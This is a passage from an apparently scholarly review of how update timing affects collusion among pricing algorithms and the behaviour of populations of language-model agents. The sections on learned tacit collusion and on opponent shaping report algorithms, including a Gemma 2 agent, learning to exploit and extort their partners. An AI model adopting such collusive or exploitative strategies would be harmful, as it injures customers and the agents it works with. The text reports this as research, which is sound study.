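Banchio and Mantegazza analyzed a similar game. Two players each have two dollars and can keep them or put them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays more, whatever the other player does. For two Q-learners that start with the same estimates, they proved that coupling is possible only if the exploration rate, the share of rounds in which each algorithm picks an action at random, is below

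$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

The limit is 18 percent for $g = 1.2$ and 67 percent for $g = 1.8$. Below it, depending on their initial estimates, the players either learn to keep their money or settle into a pattern in which they contribute at least half the time. Banchio and Mantegazza also proved that coupling disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which fits the low prices that Asker and colleagues found when algorithms learned from every price.

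### Varying how often firms update together

Coupled algorithms have to return to the high price at about the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tests what happens when this isn't guaranteed. Two firms have separate Poisson clocks that run at the same rate. When a firm's clock rings, it updates its price, and its rival updates at the same moment with probability $q$, so the firms always update together at $q = 1$ and never do at $q = 0$.

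At each update, the algorithm records its average profit since its last update, corrects its estimate for the price it was charging, and sets a new price. Both firms update together in a share $q$ of the moments when either one updates. The share of each firm's own updates that are joint is higher, $2q/(1+q)$, because the firm also takes part in joint updates triggered by its rival's clock. At $q = 0.5$, two thirds of each firm's updates coincide with its rival's.

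Conjeaud and colleagues gave the algorithms one of three kinds of information:

| What the algorithm can respond to | Collusion when firms update together ($q = 1$) | Collusion when they never do ($q = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High if exploration is low | About the competitive level |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | High | Barely above random play |
| The rival's current price | High | Still high |

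In the second and third conditions, the algorithm also takes its own last price into account.

### Algorithms without memory

For the first condition, Conjeaud and colleagues used 20 possible prices, a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed exploration rate, and averaged 100 runs for each combination of $q$ and exploration rate. With so few prices, an equilibrium of the one-shot game can have an index as high as 0.043, so they counted anything below that as competitive. The index rose with $q$, and there was hardly any collusion at low $q$. As exploration increased, the index fell at first and then rose again, but it rose only because random prices are higher on average than competitive ones.

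In the two-price market, separate updates stop the cycle at its fourth step. Suppose both algorithms charge the low price, and one updates alone and switches to the high price. That algorithm earns 0.118, instead of the 0.337 it would earn if both had switched, so its estimate of the high price's value falls and it soon switches back. Meanwhile, the rival's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.368, which gives it less reason to leave the low price when its turn comes.

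Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing $q$ in the middle of a run. Two algorithms with two prices and an exploration rate of 20 percent first updated together 100,000 times, alternating between high-price and low-price phases. Then $q$ dropped from 1 to 0. The algorithms' estimates for both prices declined steadily, and they eventually charged the low price most of the time. The switch didn't alter the payoffs, the learning rule or the current estimates, so the change in timing must have ended the coupling. The researchers report one representative run, which supports the mechanism but isn't enough to establish how quickly coupling usually breaks down.

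### Algorithms that respond to their rival's price

For the other two conditions, Conjeaud and colleagues used settings close to those of Calvano and colleagues: 15 prices, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.95 on profit one update later, and exploration that fades over time. Each algorithm updated about a million times whatever the value of $q$, so differences in the amount of learning can't explain the results. They ran 10 simulations for each value of $q$.

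They also tested whether the algorithms punished price cuts. After each run, they forced one algorithm to cut its price to a random lower level and recorded both firms' prices over the next 30 updates. (The paper gives the number of cuts per run as 10 in one place and 5 in another.) They did the same with algorithms that had updated only once, whose reactions were essentially random. They then measured how much any two reactions differed using dynamic time warping, which treats two price paths with the same shape as similar even if one is slower. Finally, they used a clustering program to group similar reactions, without labels showing which algorithms had been trained.

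If trained algorithms have learned to punish, their reactions should form a group separate from random reactions. With the average price, they did so at $q = 1$, but at $q = 0$ they were hard to distinguish from the random ones. With the current price, the program found punishment at every level of $q$.

Averages probably interfere with punishment because they hide the size and timing of a rival's price cut. Suppose a rival that has been charging 1.90 cuts its price to 1.50 for the last quarter of the interval between two updates. The average is 1.80, the same as if it had charged 1.80 throughout. An algorithm that receives only the average can't distinguish a recent deep cut from a small lasting one. When the firms always update together, this doesn't happen, because neither price changes between updates.

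An algorithm that sees the current price can respond to a price cut at its next update, whether or not the rival updates too. Klein's algorithms had the same information and never updated together, and they also often learned to collude. The two studies support each other on this point, although one used fixed turns and the other random times.

The punishment test is weaker than the one Calvano and colleagues used, because a tight cluster shows only that trained algorithms react to price cuts in similar ways, not that the reaction makes a cut unprofitable. Each setting also had only ten runs, although the difference between the two kinds of information was large.

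### Firms that reprice at different speeds

In these simulations, both firms update equally often on average, but real retailers often don't. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses high-frequency price data to study online retailers. In a letter to the UK competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe five large American retailers, some of which update prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster ones react to price changes by slower rivals and charge substantially less.

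Brown and MacKay's model predicts that fast repricing can raise every firm's price. Suppose one firm in the model market reprices so often that its price is almost always a best response to its rival's, and the slower firm knows this. If the slower firm cuts its price, the faster one will cut its own, so the slower firm will gain few customers. The slower firm does best to charge about 1.64, and the faster one responds with 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slower firm earns 0.237 and the faster one 0.295, both more than the competitive profit of 0.223.

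The collusion index for this pair is 0.38, although neither firm punishes the other or gives up any profit to keep prices high. A high index therefore can't prove collusion when firms reprice at different speeds. (In a simulation based on their data, Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing algorithms raise markups meaningfully, especially for the fastest firms.)

Brown and MacKay show in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* that a fast firm that also commits to a pricing rule for many periods can push prices above the competitive level on its own, even if its rival cares only about current profit. The fast firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and customers can end up worse off. In simulations with a rival that learned its prices, the market quickly converged to this outcome. Making the two firms update at different moments would not prevent this outcome, because it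 relies on one firm reacting to the other.

### Fuel prices in Western Australia and Germany

Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to update their prices at the same time once a day. The scheme, FuelWatch, was meant to help drivers compare prices. Conjeaud and colleagues report that the Australian competition regulator and academic economists have long argued about its effects, but that most academic evidence points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made fuel prices public but let stations change them whenever they liked. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) found that transparency increased competition there.

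The contrast fits the simulations, since prices seem to have risen where stations updated together and fallen where they didn't. But the two schemes differ in more than whether stations update together. Western Australian stations must also keep each price for a day, while German stations can respond to a rival within hours. The two markets have different firms and customers, and public prices can have opposite effects at once, because they help drivers find cheap fuel and help stations monitor each other. The Western Australian scheme also began long before learning algorithms were common, so much of the evidence on it probably reflects decisions by people. Conjeaud and colleagues present their simulations as an additional argument against such schemes and don't claim that the fuel data isolate the effect of timing.

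The best-known evidence on real pricing algorithms also comes from German stations, and it is less reassuring. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted algorithms from changes in their pricing behavior. Where two competing stations had both adopted them, margins rose by 28 percent on average according to Klein, and by up to 38 percent according to Asker and colleagues. The rise was gradual, as expected if the algorithms were learning. Freedom to choose when to update evidently didn't keep margins down, possibly because the stations' current prices were public, which is the condition under which collusion survived at $q = 0$.

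### Is learned collusion too slow to matter?

With settings in the middle of their range, the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is about 19 months if they reprice every minute and 97 years if they reprice every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also objects that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm.

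Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms can train them in simulated markets first. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what an algorithm had learned applied only to its old partner. But the new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though this still took tens of thousands of periods. The value of prior training is still in dispute, since Conjeaud and colleagues cite a study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) that found no collusive pricing when algorithms had trained outside the market in which they operated.

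Other critics think high prices arise by mistake, because the algorithms haven't explored enough. Conjeaud and colleagues attribute this view to Abada and Lambin (2023), among others. They also report that Epivent and Lambin (2024) found algorithms punishing price increases as well as cuts, even when the algorithms had learned prices below the competitive level. So reactions that look like punishment may not be what keeps prices high.

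This criticism is convincing for algorithms without memory. Spontaneous coupling happens only when the algorithms explore little, and each would earn more by undercutting. The criticism is less convincing for the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues, whose profits tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively and changed their estimates slowly. In the typical setting, each algorithm was playing a best response to the other in about half the runs, and on average an algorithm could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to its best response.

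Asker and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations can apply in one market. When algorithms learned only from the price they charged, the median price was far above the competitive level even if they gave no weight to future profit, so punishment couldn't have been the reason. When algorithms did give weight to future profit, prices were well above the competitive level even for those that learned from every price.

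### Randomizing update times

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce collusion by adding random delays to price updates. An online marketplace could do this easily if sellers submit price changes through its software, because it could then decide when each change goes live and so effectively choose $q$.

The length of the delay affects whether it prevents coupling. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* notes that retailers often run their algorithms at regular intervals, such as once an hour or once a day. Suppose two sellers both update on the hour, and the marketplace delays each update by a random amount of up to one minute. Their updates are then only 20 seconds apart on average. A seller that switches to the high price first charges it alone for about 20 seconds, and then both sellers charge it for most of an hour. Its average profit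 is almost the same as if they had switched together, so coupling would probably survive. Delays spread over the whole hour would be more likely to prevent it, but they would also hold up price changes that a seller makes for ordinary reasons, such as running low on stock.

Even long delays would do little to prevent collusion between algorithms that see each other's current prices. For these algorithms, Conjeaud and colleagues propose restricting information, for example by regulating how firms collect rivals' prices or by giving sellers only averages over time. Averages would work best combined with delays, because in the simulations they prevented collusion only when firms rarely updated at the same time. Customers would still need to see current prices, however, and firms may be able to collect any price that customers can see.

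Klein suggests the opposite rule, which is to force firms to update their prices at exactly the same time. In a market where firms take turns and respond only to the rival's current price, this would leave them nothing to base a punishment on, provided they can't respond to past prices either. But the memoryless algorithms in the other simulations also had nothing to base a punishment on, and they colluded most when they updated together. Simultaneous updates could therefore end collusion that relies on punishment but make possible a kind that doesn't.

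A regulator would need to know what a market's algorithms respond to and how they learn before choosing either rule. Changing the timing is unlikely to be enough if the algorithms respond to current prices, but spreading update times widely at random should help if they respond to nothing or only to averages. A marketplace could also tell sellers what other prices would have earned, since Banchio and Mantegazza prove that enough feedback of this kind removes spontaneous coupling, whatever the timing.

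## Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends prompts to a large language model and acts on the replies. Its behavior can change in three ways, each with its own clock:

| What changes | When it changes | Which agents revise together |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer within a conversation | When it reads new messages | All of them if the software runs in rounds, one if each agent replies in its own time |
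| Its standing prompt or stored memory | After a task, a game or a generation | Those that the operator or a selection rule picks |
| The weights of its model | At a training update or a new release | Every agent that uses the model |

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) cites Mixture-of-Agents, a method for combining models' answers, as a working example of simultaneous revision. In each round, every agent reads what all the agents wrote in the previous round.

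Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied agents playing a giving game, with strategies that changed between generations. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the top half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Half the population therefore changed at once, and because success determined which half, no fixed measure $q$ describes the process. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

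An agent prompted to play tit-for-tat changes its action whenever its partner does, but this isn't a revision because its strategy stays the same. If the forecast is about which answer a group will agree on, the answer is the strategy, and each new answer is a revision. If the forecast is about behavior in a repeated game, the strategy is the rule that maps history to action, and only a change in that rule counts. Revisions within a conversation may also be short-lived. The data in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggest that agents influence each other only through the current prompt, so clearing the prompt would probably undo the change.

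### Opinions updated in rounds and at random times

El and colleagues ran over 10,000 groups, nearly all with 32 agents, on mathematics problems and political statements with two possible answers. Each agent had its own expertise or persona, and a network determined who exchanged messages. Agents saw messages from neighbors with friendly links and neighbors with unfriendly links under separate headings. In each of the main experiment's eight rounds, all agents read their messages and answered again at the same time.

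The fitted model is a form of logit response. Write each opinion as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $F_i$ and $U_i$ be the sums of the opinions of agent $i$'s friendly and unfriendly neighbors. The agent's next opinion is $+1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = w_F F_i + w_U U_i + g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is its own leaning on the question. The weight on a friendly neighbor was between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the language model and the kind of question. The weight on an unfriendly neighbor was never above 0.73 and was clearly negative in only one of eight cases, so agents seldom moved away from neighbors they supposedly disagreed with. This helps explain why groups tended towards consensus.

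Links have the same weight in both directions, so this rule has a potential function. The formula for long-run shares therefore applies when agents revise one at a time, but not when they revise in synchronous rounds. Two friends with opposite opinions, no leanings and no other neighbors behave much like the mismatched stag hunters. With GPT-4o-mini's weight of 3.00 for political statements, they swap opinions 91 percent of the time if they revise together, and agree 95 percent of the time if one revises first. El and colleagues acknowledge that synchronized updates can cause oscillations, and *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) uses asynchronous updates partly to suppress them.

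In the synchronous experiment, El and colleagues scored predictions by balanced accuracy, which gives changes of opinion as much weight as the more common cases of no change. Always predicting no change from one round to the next scores 50. The fitted model scored 75 to 86. When predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions, it scored 61 to 77, compared with 53 to 65 for assuming that no agent ever changes its opinion. It also did well in a group of 64 that mixed agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two more capable models.

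A separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini used random times. El and colleagues divided each time step into 1,000 slots and gave every agent a chance of 0.5/1,000 of revising in each slot. If two agents landed in the same slot, they revised in random order. This is one-at-a-time revision with approximate Poisson clocks, and agents who revised late in a step could read messages written earlier in it. The next table compares the two experiments by ordinary accuracy, for predictions from initial opinions on networks that weren't used to fit the model. Both rows use the version of the model that allows for agents who skip a step:

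| Schedule | Political: model | Political: no change | Mathematics: model | Mathematics: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous rounds | 80.3% | 71.6% | 67.8% | 57.7% |
| Random times | 78.5% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 65.0% |

The model's accuracy was similar under both schedules, but its advantage over predicting no change fell from about 9 or 10 points to 1 or 2 when agents revised at random times. This is partly because those agents revised four times on average instead of eight, so "no change" was right more often. The evidence that the model predicts opinion changes is therefore much weaker for random times.

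The model still has to include the schedule. A version that assumed every agent revised in every step scored only 62.8 and 54.7 percent on the random-time data, well below the "no change" prediction, even though El and colleagues had fitted it to the same kind of data.

Even the synchronous results don't allow a confident forecast for a single group, because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. The model was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be, with average errors of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

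### Memory, networks and conventions

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, studied a game with ten equally good equilibria. Sixteen agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash formed a network in which each had three neighbors. In each round, two randomly selected neighbors each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Exactly two linked agents revise in each round, so the process is neither one-at-a-time nor independent revision.

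Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested agents that remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They ran 18 simulations for each memory length on each of eight networks. Four networks were decentralized, with short paths between agents, and the other four were centralized or had tight local clusters.

| Network and memory | Matching choices at the end | Rounds until the number of letters in use settled |
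|---|---|---|
| Decentralized, 2 interactions | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralized, 10 interactions | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralized, 2 interactions | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralized, 10 interactions | 89.1% | 190 |

With longer memory, populations settled more slowly on decentralized networks and faster on centralized ones. Centralized networks with long memory settled fastest because each cluster soon fixed on a letter, but different clusters often kept different letters, so the population often settled without agreeing. Agents that linked clusters matched their partners less often, especially with longer memories, probably because they remembered conflicting choices.

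Each agent takes part in one round in eight, so it makes about 24 choices in 190 rounds and about 116 in 926. A forecaster who expects agents to agree within a short task should check how many choices each agent will make.

A model in which agents make a noisy best response to their partners' recent letters fitted the agents' choices better than one in which they repeat whichever letters had succeeded. This is good evidence that language-model agents can behave as the theory assumes, at least when the prompt states the payoffs and tells them to maximize their score. But every letter had the same payoff, so the experiment can't show whether rare errors would select a risk-dominant convention over one with a higher payoff.

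Agents can also settle without agreeing. In an experiment from *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), each agent names a time on a clock face and is then told to move halfway towards its neighbors' average (a learning rate of 0.5). If the times are evenly spaced around the clock, that average can equal the agent's own time. Agents that follow the instruction closely then stay where they are, and the disagreement persists. Agents at a medium effort setting moved 49 percent of the way to the average, while those at minimal effort moved 22 percent on average, with much more scatter.

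### Agents that cooperate without adapting

Equilibrium selection requires agents to revise their strategies in response to payoffs, and many language-model agents barely do. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability $p$. The group does best if each player contributes nothing when $p$ is below 1/2 and 20 units in total when $p$ is above 1/2.

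When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk. Four also contributed when $p$ was zero and contributing could only cost them money. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered:

| Average contribution | $p = 0$, original prompt | $p = 0$, goal stated | $p = 0.1$, goal stated | $p = 0.9$, goal stated |
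|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why some others contributed 20 units at $p = 0.1$, but it can't explain contributing at zero risk. Several models answered correctly when asked which strategy earned more, and then contributed the same amount as before.

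The agents did react to each other. In games with scripted partners who always contributed a fixed amount, the partners' behavior explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in four models' contributions, and risk explained at most 5 percent. Risk would have explained half of the variation if the models had always played the best response. They played it in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response was also the fair share.

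A population of such agents can still adapt if their operators replace models that earn less. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from real games to calculate what would happen if agents copied the models of higher earners, one agent at a time. With six agents, this process favored Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners, and groups reached the target less often. With 30 agents, at moderate and high risk, it favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly the fair share. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and similar studies apply selection to the agents themselves. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), cultural evolution led groups of 64 to mostly selfish strategies in three social dilemmas, while groups of four remained more cooperative in two of them.

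Groups with similar average behavior can also differ in how their agents revise their strategies. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language-model agents to repeat an experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma on large networks in simultaneous rounds. Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average. As with the people, cooperation among its agents fell after the first rounds and then leveled off.

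But the agents varied less than people did. On a lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 among agents and 0.17 among people. After defecting, agents on the lattice also became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. A forecast fitted only to average cooperation could therefore fail if the network or the payoffs changed. The agents' similarity may matter too, because a few unusually reciprocal learners led the recovery of cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations.

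### Replacing a shared model

When a developer replaces a model, every agent that uses it changes at once, unless operators can choose when to switch. In El and colleagues' mixed group of 64 agents, for example, replacing one of the two models would change 32 of them at once and leave the other 32 unchanged.

Replacing a model that many agents share differs from simultaneous revision in the theory, where agents revise together but err separately. With 101 stag hunters, it takes 34 separate errors to leave the all-stag equilibrium. If all 101 use the same model, one new version that chooses hare is enough, so counting errors agent by agent would greatly overstate the equilibrium's stability. This follows from the definitions, but none of the experiments here tested it by replacing a model partway through a run.

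Comparisons between models suggest that the effect of replacing the model would depend on the game. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 decisions from their convention experiment and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 94 percent. A replacement might therefore leave an established convention in place. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the nine models cooperated at markedly different levels with the same payoffs and network. Versions of one model with altered alignment training also behaved differently from the original.

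Replacing even one agent's model can change whether a group reaches its target. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall.

### Fast adaptation in context, slow training of weights

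An agent can adapt to a partner within a conversation, while training changes its weights much more slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this combination can lead to cooperation. Their agents were small recurrent networks rather than language models. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, and one of the two training methods retrained them after every 20,000 games.

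Half of each agent's games were against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced. Weis and colleagues separated the path to cooperation into three steps:

1. Agents trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out their partner's strategy during a game and play a best response to it.
2. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. It steered its partner into cooperating while taking the larger share of the payoff for itself.
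3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training reinforced the change.

Agents trained on the full mixture ended up cooperating, but they defected if they met only other learners or knew from the start whom they were facing. A difference between fast and slow adaptation was therefore not enough to produce cooperation without varied partners whom the agents could not identify at the start. The third step was also unstable under the other training method, where some pairs later returned to defection.

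Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model, by updating their weights at different intervals. The fast learner updated after each 20-round game and the slow one after every five games. The slow learner also received a summary of all five games and was trained to maximize its total payoff across them, including games played after its partner had updated.

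| Game | Payoffs when both learn fast | Slow learner's payoff | Fast learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Two fast learners reached one of the game's two equilibria, but when one learner was slow, it always got the equilibrium it preferred. In the stag hunt, nine of ten pairs of fast learners settled on hunting hare, while every pair with one slow learner settled on stag. Having one slow learner therefore led to exploitation in chicken, where the players' interests conflicted, and to coordination in the stag hunt, where they agreed.

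The slow learner won almost every round of matching pennies because it had learned to exploit how its partner updated. In two-timescale theory, a slow learner without foresight settles at equilibrium in this game, with an average payoff near zero, so speed alone doesn't explain the result. Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that the extra information was not enough without the slower, longer-term training.

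Weis and colleagues expect their mechanism to apply to foundation models, which already adapt in context and are trained on varied tasks. The agents they tested were much simpler, and both agents in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment learned through weight updates. So neither experiment shows what happens when language models adapt to each other in context while training slowly changes their weights.

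### Tested and extrapolated predictions

| Prediction | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Agents play a noisy best response to recent behavior | Tested: a good description of the convention game, a poor one of most models in the collective-risk game |
| A slow learner with foresight can choose the equilibrium | Tested in pairs of one small model |
| The update schedule changes which equilibrium a group reaches | Extrapolated: El and colleagues used two schedules but didn't compare where groups ended |
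| Rare errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium | Extrapolated: all conventions in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's game paid the same |
| Unequal learning rates preserve reciprocity | Extrapolated from gradient learners |
| A new version of a shared model can move a whole population | Extrapolated from comparisons between models |

The effect of the schedule should be fairly easy to test because El and colleagues have published their code and data. One could run the same groups from the same starting opinions under both schedules, give each agent the same number of revisions, and compare how often the groups end on each side.
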